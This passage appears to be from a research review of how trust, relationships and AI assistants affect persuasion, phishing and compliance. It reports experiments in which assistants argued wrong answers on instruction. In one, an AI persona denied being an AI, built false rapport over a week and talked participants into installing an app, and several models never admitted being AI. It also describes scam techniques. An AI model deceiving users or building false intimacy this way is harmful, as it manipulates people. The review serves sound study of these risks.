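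Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a 100-point scale. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, since every participant started on the opposite side and there was no control group that skipped the debate. The chatbot's supposed nationality made no significant difference to the shift. Liu and colleagues could rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more, and calculated that the data were about 12 times more probable if the label had no effect than if it had one. That ratio was only 3.5 for the surveillance topic, where a foreign source should arouse the most suspicion, so the evidence against an effect is weaker there.

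### Why stated trust and persuasion come apart

Before the debate, participants had rated the Chinese chatbot 0.26 standard deviations lower than the American one on "human-like trust", which covers honesty and goodwill, but had rated the two as equally competent. In Hovland's terms, the Chinese label lowered perceived trustworthiness but not perceived expertise. Gallegos and colleagues review studies in which people preferred content from humans to content from AI in news, public health messages, appeals for donations and social media posts, because they saw AI sources as less trustworthy or less accurate.

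These findings are consistent with the experiments on attitudes. Rating a source's credibility brings the source to mind, but answering a question about surveillance does not, so people may fail to use what they know about the source, as in the sleeper-effect experiments. Chatbot users can also judge a chatbot by what it says. After three rounds of debate, participants in Liu and colleagues' study rated the two chatbots about equally objective.

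A second reason is that the source should limit persuasion only when readers have to take its word for the evidence. A reader who hears that social media damages concentration can compare the claim with her own experience. This explanation fits the national-origin experiment well, but it fits Gallegos and colleagues' experiment less well because its messages contained evidence that few participants could have checked on the spot.

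The small size of the trust difference also explains part of the gap. Suppose one standard deviation more trust adds a quarter of a standard deviation to attitude change, which is about as strong as the link between perceived competence and persuasion in one of Liu and colleagues' four groups. A trust difference of 0.26 standard deviations would then change attitudes by less than 0.07 standard deviations, a quarter of the smallest effect their experiment could reliably detect. An experiment can therefore find a clear difference in trust ratings but no difference in persuasion, even when trust does affect persuasion.

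In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 Americans either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the tool video reported more trust in the models' output than those who saw the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale). The machine and no-video groups were in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. The companion video also led people to credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions.

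In a follow-up with 604 people, participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about three quarters of the time, whichever video they had seen (74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video). They agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent answers but 62% of those that contradicted themselves, and this fell to 57% among participants who had seen the machine video. Whether Theta was right made no reliable difference to how often they agreed.

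Chen and colleagues' participants therefore judged each answer by its text, and their general opinion of language models had little influence on whether they accepted it. Judging answers this way gives readers some protection against sloppy answers, but none against a false answer that is coherent. The participants had little else to go on because the researchers had chosen questions outside common knowledge.

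### Following an assistant against experts

An AI system may also contradict a source that readers have good reason to believe. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and about experts who had assessed the risks and recommended a budget to cover them. They decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Finally, they decided on the budget again.

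The assistant came in four versions that used the same arguments. Its tone was either neutral or warm, and the warm versions used greetings, emojis and praise for the user's questions. It either explained its points in general terms or related them to the user's job, studies or hobbies, which Yazan and colleagues call contextualization. The neutral assistant with general explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most, although earlier work had given reasons to expect both warmth and contextualization to help persuasion. Warmth alone and contextualization alone each weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the assistant with both was about as persuasive as the one with neither.

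Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations that they did not test. Praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The contextualized answers were also about 21 words longer, and the added analogies contained no information about the budget. None of the versions significantly changed participants' trust in the assistant, so trust does not explain the differences.

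The decisions show a different pattern from the confidence ratings. Between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between versions. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. People who described themselves as more familiar with AI were more likely to follow the assistant, although they rated its competence lower.

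Yazan and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every participant talked to an assistant and no group heard the same objections from a person or read them. Participants had read the experts' case once, then questioned an assistant that criticized it and had the last word. Many might have changed their minds after any one-sided rebuttal. The decision also had no consequences for them, and neither side was right or wrong. The experiment does show that an assistant can talk a majority of people out of a decision based on expert advice without flattering them or knowing anything about them.

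### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues used questions with correct answers, so they could see whether people stop following a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

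The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. The first two rows come from separate experiments, while the last two come from a single experiment that randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. In that experiment, the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who followed the assistant gave up a right answer.

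| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about, correctly | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant was sure about, correctly | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, participants relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference, which fits Merdes and colleagues' simulations. The first row needs some caution because people who are unsure often change their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the 61% who followed a discredited assistant was about 20 percentage points above chance. For questions that participants had answered confidently, the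 chance rate was below 3%.

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the randomised experiment, when they initially disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded them 81% of the time when its answer was true and 48% when it was false. They resisted many of the false answers but did not go on to treat the assistant as unreliable. Even when people had a lower opinion of an assistant, they often did not rely on it less. In one of the experiments without feedback, people correctly judged that the good assistant had made fewer errors than the bad one, yet they followed both equally. Participants who did get feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still followed it on the final question.

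Readers may rely on an assistant they rate poorly because they compare its knowledge with their own. Someone who has no idea whether a ball or a hoop rolls faster may think little of an assistant and still prefer its answer to a guess. But if the assistant has been wrong every time on a two-choice question, the sensible response is to choose the other answer. To do that, the reader must suspect that the assistant is misleading her on purpose, and participants were poor at this. They thought the assistant was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have instructions to mislead them.

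In a fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The model won agreement in 83% of conversations and the human advisers in 65%. The model was already ahead in the first conversation, before either had a track record, which suggests that trust in these systems starts high and falls only with evidence of error. But the researchers did not tell participants who their adviser was, and the model's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and much more likely to include mathematics. Its lead could therefore come entirely from better explanations. Although 94% of the participants who had talked to the model guessed that it was an AI, they still followed its advice.

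A good record helped the model more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. They often explained even correct answers poorly, so participants may not have given them credit for being right.

These results come from five short conversations in one session, without rewards for correct answers, and most participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates of about 21. People might check more when their money or health is at stake, and less after months of contact and growing attachment to an assistant.

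### What labels and warnings can do

Chatbots already carry a warning, usually a line saying that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that line with a series of cards, each describing one risk of language models and giving an example of a bad answer. Most of the 500 American participants worked through the cards before seeing five health conversations with a chatbot. The rest saw the same conversations with only the standard line. Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among those who had read the cards and 3.13 among the others, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones did. Adding an explanation of how language models produce errors had no significant effect.

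Lowering trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before. It may have been, since in the group that saw only the standard line, the people who understood language models least trusted them most. But a reader who distrusts every answer a little more is no better at telling good answers from bad ones. Overall, the cards did not make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on AI; only those who already knew more about AI gained confidence. The cards did have some selective effect, reducing people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but not for emotional companionship. All of these results are self-reported, and Zhou and colleagues never asked participants to accept or reject a piece of advice. The experiments with Theta and with the assistant that was always wrong make it unsafe to assume that lower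 stated trust means less reliance.

An authorship label has a narrower use than a warning. It identifies the text as composed by a model, which readers may want to know for its own sake. Gallegos and colleagues note that labels might also slow the spread of AI-generated material, though their study did not test this. The label's basic weakness as protection against persuasion is that it does not identify who decided what the text should say. GPT-4o argued for and against surveillance depending on who was reading. GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used for their first three experiments, defended right and wrong answers as instructed. The label "Written by AI" would have been true in every case, but it would not have helped readers distinguish honest advice from dishonest advice.

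Information about accuracy is more useful. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on AI systems that they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate. In their own randomised experiment, the final advice was always wrong. Learning the correct answers to earlier questions cut reliance on the previously inaccurate assistant from 48% to 21%, but raised reliance on the previously accurate one from 38% to 67%. Participants who had good evidence for trusting their assistant were therefore the most likely to follow its wrong advice.

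## How an existing relationship affects compliance and the detection of lies

Readers usually know a newspaper or a chatbot only by reputation, but they share a history with a friend, a colleague or a partner. That history affects how credible the sender seems, how hard it is to refuse a request, and whether the reader thinks to check the message.

### What a known sender brings

Past dealings give the reader evidence of a sender's reliability, which raises or lowers r in the Bayesian model. They also lead the reader to expect goodwill, for example that a friend who knows little about cars won't recommend a bad one on purpose. Refusing a friend has social consequences, such as an awkward conversation, while ignoring a stranger usually has none. People may also check a familiar sender's messages less, and so miss a wrong address or an odd turn of phrase.

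A sender's reliability and goodwill affect what a reader believes, but the consequences of refusing can change what she does even when her belief stays the same. An employee may obey a superior's request that she thinks is probably false. Similarly, a reader may comply with a doubtful request in a friend's name but refuse the same request from a stranger, even though she thinks both are equally likely to be genuine. Checking matters earlier, while the reader is still judging whether a request is genuine. If she never looks for signs of forgery, she won't find the evidence that would have made her more doubtful.

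An experiment that only compares a friend's request with a stranger's cannot separate the effects of belief, social pressure and how carefully people check the message. To isolate belief, researchers can ask people in private how far they accept a claim, without requesting anything of them. Giving the friend something to gain would then separate trust in the friend's goodwill from trust in the friend's reliability. Researchers can test social pressure by varying whether the sender will find out about a refusal, and test checking by planting a fault in the message and recording who notices. The field experiments on friends do not vary these factors one at a time, though some trials of texts from strangers do vary social pressure on its own.

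### The Indiana University experiment

*Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2005; final version published 2007) describes an experiment on Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. The researchers used public information from social network sites to identify who was friends with whom. In April 2005, they sent students an email that appeared to come from a friend, with a link to a site outside the university that asked for their university username and password. A control group received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The researchers checked each password through the university's login service, without storing it, so the results count only people who entered real credentials.

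| Apparent sender | Recipients | Entered valid credentials | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | 487 | 349 | 72% (68–76%) |
| An unknown person at the university | 94 | 15 | 16% (9–23%) |

Jagatic and colleagues found that women were more likely than men to enter their credentials when a message appeared to come from a friend (77% against 65%). The message worked better when the apparent friend was of the opposite sex, but mainly among men, 68% of whom complied with a woman and 53% with another man. Among women, 78% complied with a male friend and 76% with a female one.

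Students of computing and related subjects were the least susceptible, at 36%. Science students had the largest gap between the two conditions, as 77 of 96 gave their credentials to an apparent friend and none of 17 gave theirs to the stranger. But 17 is a small group. If the true rate were 16%, as in the whole control group, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of no victims. Differences between year groups were small enough to be due to chance.

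Jagatic and colleagues conclude that the friend's name led people to overlook important clues. The browser showed an address that did not belong to the university, and after logging in, people saw a false notice that the server was overloaded. Some returned and entered their password again, a few of them more than 80 times. This shows that many victims did not check, but it does not show that friendship was the reason, because people in the control group could have missed the same clues. The results count only those who both followed the link and logged in, so they do not show whether the friend's name made students less careful at the password page or only more willing to open the link.

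A programming error in a third condition produced some further evidence. Students were meant to receive a message that a friend had forwarded from a group of friends, but the program sent it to the person who had supposedly written the original, so recipients saw a message under their own name that they had never written. Despite this clear sign that something was wrong, 139 of 260 (53%) entered their credentials. These students had been chosen for their many connections, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

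The social consequences of refusing probably explain little of the gap, because a friend might notice the lack of a reply but could not see whether the recipient had typed in a password. Rates this high also occur without friendship. Jagatic and colleagues cite an exercise at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link in an email from a fictitious colonel. The cadets had no history with him but had a reason to obey him, though following a link is a smaller step than entering a password.

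The 72% is not a reliable estimate of how often a message that impersonates a friend usually succeeds. The targets were students at one university, and the researchers picked people who had made a lot of information about themselves public. In 2005, social network sites were new, and many participants did not understand how easily someone could forge a sender's address. Some were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. The control group was also small, and its messages came from a university address, which suggested that the sender belonged to the same institution. A sender with no connection to the students might have succeeded with fewer than 16% of them.

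### Texts from friends and texts from strangers

Researchers can use voting reminders to test how a relationship affects compliance with honest messages. Public records show who voted, so they do not have to rely on self-reports. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021), Schein, Vafa and colleagues studied an app called Outvote during the 2018 US midterm elections. Users chose which phone contacts to remind, and the app offered a ready-made message for each in turn. In lists of five or more, it skipped each contact with a probability of 5%. The skipped contacts served as a control group of people whom a friend had also meant to text.

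The randomisation was imperfect because many users gave up before the end of their list, and some went back to contacts the app had skipped. The main analysis covers 27,464 people who were not too far down a list and whose voting records the researchers could match with confidence. Among them, 43% of those the app had not skipped received a text, as did 17% of those it had skipped. Turnout was 78.9% among those not skipped and 75.9% among those skipped. After adjustment for 85 characteristics, such as age and past voting, the difference in turnout was 2.09 percentage points.

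That figure is the effect of assignment, which includes people who never got a text. For about a quarter of people, being skipped determined whether they got one. Dividing the figure by that share gives an effect of 8.3 points for those people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 15.3 points, so the true effect could be quite ordinary for such a campaign or among the largest ever measured.

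Texts from strangers did much less in the same election. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that texts raised turnout by 0.25 points in an experiment with 7.1 million people, run with Vote.org. VoteAmerica's *2018*, an overview of 16 trials of texts to people with no prior relationship to the sender, gives an average of 0.26 points. Both figures appear to come from the same Vote.org campaign, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Schein and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis with an average of 0.44 points for texts from organisations. Because those texts reach over 90% of their targets, the fair comparison is with the 2.09 points by assignment or the 8.3 points among people actually reached.

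The wording of the friends' texts does not explain the difference well, because about 98% of the Outvote messages were the default text or a minor variant of it, and Vote.org had written the most common message. But the recipients differed, since Outvote users chose people they knew, most of whom voted anyway, while the strangers' texts went mainly to people less likely to vote. No experiment has randomly assigned people from the same group to receive the same text from either a friend or a stranger.

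Later results were weaker. In a follow-up on the 2020 presidential election, *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, Schein, Blei and Green used the same app but randomised the order of the contacts on each list. They estimated an effect of 2.21 points on people who received a text because of their position on the list, with an interval from −2.30 to 6.72. This probably rules out an effect as large as that of 2018, but not a moderate effect or none. They suggest that record turnout in 2020 left less room for improvement. VoteAmerica's texts to strangers in that election did not significantly raise turnout either.

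In the 2022 Georgia Senate run-off, canvassers stopped people in public places and asked them to text five friends or relatives. Vote Rev Action Fund's *High traffic on-the-spot relational turnout* (2023) reports that researchers had already assigned every registered voter to be texted or not. Among the 33,484 friends named, turnout was 0.51 percentage points higher for those assigned to receive a text. An outside analyst estimated 0.44 points after keeping some records that the organisation had excluded as probably fraudulent. Neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the organisation that ran the trial promotes this method of campaigning.

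| Apparent sender | Election | Effect of assignment (points) | Effect on those reached (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 2018 midterms | 2.09 | 8.3 |
| Strangers | 2018 midterms | 0.25 | – |
| Friends | 2020 presidential | – | 2.21 |
| Friends and relatives | 2022 Georgia run-off | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Strangers, one text | 2018 Georgia run-off | 0.39 | – |
| Strangers, two texts | 2018 Georgia run-off | 0.57 | – |

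In Georgia's 2022 Senate run-off, friends did no better than strangers had done in a run-off four years earlier, but this comparison may understate the friends' influence. Mann and Haenschen, in *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience*, found that campaign methods had effects 33% to 76% smaller in elections that attract a lot of public attention, and the 2022 run-off came with a great deal of competing advertising. A canvasser was also standing next to the sender, which may have made the texts less like ordinary messages between friends.

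These trials suggest a friend's text can work better than a stranger's, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain, and only the 2018 study found a large one. *Turnout Nation* (Green and McClellan, 2020) tested a stronger treatment, in which 43 volunteers contacted friends, relatives and neighbours before local elections. Schein, Blei and Green describe its effects as large, but the volunteers often spoke to people live and more than once, so the study provides little evidence about text alone.

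Schein and colleagues offer three untested explanations. Personal appeals may work better than mass messages, people may pay more attention to someone they know, and a friend may exert social pressure. VoteAmerica's trials show that social pressure can work without a relationship. A text reminding people that whether they vote is public record raised turnout by 0.50 points, while the organisation's standard text raised it by 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Strangers sent both texts, so the difference comes from the message. In a Mississippi run-off, however, the same comparison showed no difference.

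Someone who receives a reminder to vote from a friend does not need to rely on the friend's expertise, and she loses little if she fails to check the message. Any advantage for friends therefore probably comes from attention, goodwill or the wish not to disappoint someone. In the Indiana experiment, belief in the message probably mattered more than these factors, because nobody would have been disappointed in a student who kept her password to herself. These explanations are inferred from what each request involved, since neither experiment randomised the reasons for complying.

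### Why people believe by default

People mostly believe strangers too. The communication researcher Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory to explain why. He defines the truth-default as a passive presumption of honesty, in which the possibility of deception does not come to mind (Levine, 2014). Truth bias is the tendency to believe that messages are honest regardless of whether they are. A reader who wonders whether a message is honest and wrongly decides that it is may show truth bias, but she has already left the truth-default. According to the theory, people leave it because of triggers such as an obvious motive for lying, a conflict with facts they know or a warning from someone else.

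Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled results from over 24,000 people who had tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Levine and his colleagues call this difference the veracity effect and attribute it to truth bias, the tendency to judge most messages honest, which makes people right about most truths and wrong about most lies.

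The 54% depends on the mix of truths and lies, which experimenters almost always split equally, according to *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025). Suppose instead that 5% of messages are deceptive, and that a reader judges truths and lies as accurately as the people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. She would sort 10,000 messages as follows.

| | 9,500 honest messages | 500 deceptive messages |
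|---|---|---|
| She judges them honest | 5,795 | 265 |
| She judges them deceptive | 3,705 | 235 |

The careful reader is right about 60.3% of the messages. A reader who believed everything would be right about 95% of them, though she would miss all 500 deceptions. The careful reader catches 235 of those but also rejects 3,705 honest messages. Of the messages she judges deceptive, 6% are deceptive, barely more than the 5% among all messages.

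Acting on her impression of which messages are honest helps only if believing a deceptive message does between about 16 and 22 times as much harm as rejecting an honest one. Below that range, she does better to believe every message, and above it, to reject every message. Believing by default is sensible in ordinary conversation, where lies are usually harmless and constant suspicion would ruin friendships.

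The truth-default is a much worse policy for a message that asks for a password or a large payment, where one mistake can do more harm than hundreds of delayed replies. Deception is also likely to be more common among such requests than among messages in general, so the 5% figure no longer applies. Readers can check a request by phoning the apparent sender, which takes little time and gives far better evidence than an impression of honesty. But readers who believe messages by default have no reason to call unless something makes them suspicious.

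A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people judge honesty using whatever evidence they have. When a message offers no useful clues, they rely on what they know about the situation, including how often people lie in it. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, compare the two theories and find that they predict much of the same behaviour but explain it by different processes. A student who logged in for an apparent friend may have weighed the friend's record and decided that the message was safe, or may never have considered whether it was. Many students disregarded the wrong address, which fits the second possibility more easily, but a quick and careless estimate would lead to the same behaviour.

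### Whether closeness helps people detect lies

Someone who knows the sender well should be better at detecting his lies, because she knows how he normally talks or writes and can notice a departure from it. Thomas Feeley and colleagues (1995) gave some support to this idea in *Baseline Familiarity in Lie Detection*, where people judged a person's honesty more accurately after watching recordings of that person telling the truth. The viewers were strangers to the person they judged, so they had seen how the person behaved when honest but had no affection for them.

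Friends and partners can also check a claim against facts they already know. A wife may know that the train her husband blames for his lateness does not run on Sundays. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) found in *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* that people given relevant background information distinguished lies from truths with much better than the usual 54% accuracy. For *How People Really Detect Lies*, Hee Sun Park and colleagues (2002) asked students how they had discovered a lie. Most said they had learned of it later from other people, physical evidence or a confession. Close friends have more chances than strangers to discover lies in these ways, but they may do so too late to stop a payment.

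People are more inclined to believe those they are close to. Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks studied dating couples in *Deception Detection and Relationship Development* (1986) and proposed that as partners become closer, they grow more confident that they can tell when the other is lying. They proposed that this confidence makes partners more inclined to judge each other honest, so they miss more lies. Bond and DePaulo likewise found that people tend to regard those they are interacting with as honest. McCornack and Levine reported in 1990 that arousing some suspicion could make partners more accurate, which suggests that they were still able to detect lies but closeness had taken away their reason to try.

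The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because familiarity could make a person better at telling lies from truths and still leave her more exposed to deception. In an invented example, a woman judges 30% of her partner's lies and 15% of his truths to be deceptive. With equal numbers of each, she is right 57.5% of the time, which is better than Bond and DePaulo's average. Her suspicion is also better evidence of a lie, since a lie is twice as likely as a truth to arouse it, compared with 1.2 times as likely for the average judge. Yet she catches only 30% of the lies, while the average judge catches 47%. A study that reports only overall accuracy would not reveal that she misses more lies.

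Much of this research used speech or video and lies that experimenters asked people to tell. In text, the reader's baseline is the sender's writing style, habits and usual requests for favours. Familiarity may therefore help a reader more in detecting an impostor than in detecting a friend's lie, because the friend still writes in their own style. The Indiana students had this advantage because they knew the supposed sender. Some contacted the friend named on the email, but most of those who logged in did so within the first 12 hours. A baseline offers even less protection when someone has formed the relationship in order to deceive, since the liar also wrote the earlier messages that the reader would use for comparison.

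## How trust built through repeated messages affects compliance

Some relationships consist only of messages. Members of a volunteer software project may work together for years without meeting, many people write to a chatbot every day, and a fraudster may write to a stranger to gain her trust. In these relationships, the reader has little evidence about the sender beyond what the sender chooses to write.

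### How a stranger becomes a trusted correspondent

Regular messages make the sender part of the reader's day, so she notices when he is silent. If his replies respond to what she wrote the day before, they suggest that he is listening and cares about her answers. People also tend to confide in someone who has confided in them, and a reader who has told the sender a secret and not been harmed by it has some reason to think he means well. Small requests take her little effort, and each one she grants makes the next seem more normal.

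*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes the romance-baiting industry, in which scammers spend weeks or months building a romantic or platonic attachment by text and then steer the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 5 victims and 145 insiders, of whom 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust. Senior staff took over to ask for large sums.

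The workers dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept raising doubts. The victims who reach the final request are therefore a selected group, and the money these operations make is weak evidence of how most people would respond.

One victim refused to invest for a long time and told the scammer that it looked risky. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for causing discomfort and asked for help managing his own account instead. He then began talking about a future together, and the victim gradually gave in.

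Victims of romance baiting also see early profits, and many can withdraw real money at first. Accurate feedback often helps people resist bad advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people followed a bad adviser less often when the researchers told them the correct answers. But in romance baiting, the scammers control the investment site as well as the conversation, so the feedback is false too.

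The foot-in-the-door technique uses a small request to prepare someone for a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it by telephone in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They asked Californian housewives to let a team of men spend two hours in their homes listing household products. Of the 36 women who received only this request, 8 agreed. Of another 36 who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier, 19 agreed. A third group of 36 had received an earlier call from the same organisation that asked nothing of them, and 10 agreed. Doing a small favour seems to have mattered more than having heard from the caller before, although the groups were small enough to leave that comparison uncertain.

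A record of small kept promises is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose a reader thinks a new correspondent has a 70% chance of being reliable, a 25% chance of being careless and a 5% chance of being a patient deceiver. A reliable person keeps every small promise, a careless one keeps half, and a deceiver keeps them all because the plan depends on it. After five kept promises, the chances are about 92% for reliable, 1% for careless and 7% for deceiver. The reader is right to trust the correspondent more, even though the chance of deception has risen from 5% to 7%.

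The large request should then change her mind. If a reliable correspondent would propose such an investment only 2% of the time and the deceiver always would, the proposal raises the probability of deception from 7% to about 78%. She will reach that conclusion only if she treats the request itself as evidence about the sender. If she relies only on the trust she has already built up, she will still put the chance that he is reliable at 92%.

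### A week with a human partner and an AI partner

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. None described a fully automated operation, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper. The researchers ran a seven-day experiment to test whether a model could build trust on its own.

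The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and affiliated networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training. The other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its messages had added delays and typing errors, it was instructed to deny being an AI, and it could restart a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a one-week plan based on scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

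Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the AI partner more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, which covers being able to confide in someone (p = 0.004), and for felt connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability, meaning whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and on a separate measure of online trust (p = 0.085), but these differences were not statistically significant. In Hovland's terms, the advantage was mostly in perceived goodwill, and none of the scales measured expertise.

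The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, and the human partner persuaded 18%. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test of it. With 22 participants, the percentages correspond to about 10 people and 4 people. Everyone had both partners, so the comparison depends on the people who installed only one app. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and none only with the human. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If even one person complied only with the human, the figure rises to 7%.

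The two requests also differed in that the human partner recommended a puzzle game, while the AI partner asked for a review of a productivity app it claimed to have helped a friend improve. Some participants may have wanted a productivity app more than a game, or found it harder to refuse a favour than to ignore a recommendation. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason to think either app was safe.

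Participants also had much more contact with the AI, which received 70% to 80% of their messages. They may have written more because they trusted it, or trusted it more because it was always ready to talk. The human partners were university employees, who had neither the experience of real scammers nor the threat of punishment that drives many of them. Gressel and colleagues say these partners were therefore probably less effective than a criminal operation can be. The experiment therefore cannot show that the AI would outperform real scammers.

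The experiment's most important limitation as evidence about repeated messages is that everyone who received the request had already had a week of conversation with the sender. It compares two ways of building trust during that week, but it does not measure how much the week itself adds to compliance. A stranger asking on the first day might have persuaded fewer people or just as many.

The study by Gressel and colleagues does show that an AI could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect one. Some participants became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. One participant asked their partner whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed the excuse it gave. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which.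 People guessing at random would almost never do so well, so the messages must have contained real clues, although Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight. As truth-default theory would predict, participants used those clues only after learning that there was a deception to find.

The researchers gave the persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 and asked each model five questions about whether it was an AI, 20 times per question. None ever disclosed that it was an AI. Newer models have since replaced all three. They are likely to be more capable correspondents but may also answer such questions differently, so the compliance rates and the denials may not apply to them.

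Automatic filters did no better with 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. They flagged only a few messages, all harmless, because almost no message in the early stages of this fraud looks wrong on its own.

### One model made warmer or colder

As the Harborview experiment suggested, a warm tone has a small and inconsistent effect in a single conversation. A much larger pair of trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested warmth over a month of contact. The trials varied the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour in the model Llama-3.1-70B. This behaviour included showing personality, humour and simulated emotion, claiming lived experience, gradually revealing things about itself and expressing interest in the user as a person.

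A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in successive layers. The researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. From most of these they learned a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added at one layer and the second kind more likely when subtracted. If h is the model's internal state at that layer and v is the vector, the altered state is

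h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model is steered. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 is the unaltered model. Steering is more complicated than giving the model written instructions to be warm or cold, but it is harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different style, models steered at λ = ±1.5 barely changed, while models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

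In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 stayed until the end. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one session, and 87% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or government policy, and to use a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't.

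The table shows average differences on 100-point scales in the four-week trial. Warm versions have λ above 0, and cold versions have λ below 0.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold versions | Personal minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
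| Comfortable disclosing personal matters | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Saw the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Warmth had its largest effects on how people saw the AI, while the subject of the conversations had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. The gap in reliance between personal and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in disclosure more than doubled. These results fit the idea that mutual disclosure builds trust. But the reliance score partly measured whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and people have more chances to do that after discussing their job than after debating policy.

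Attachment peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, λ = 0.5, and declined at the strongest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.3. Giving a model memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants could easily tell whether their model had it. Participants thought the warm versions remembered more about them, even when those versions had no memory.

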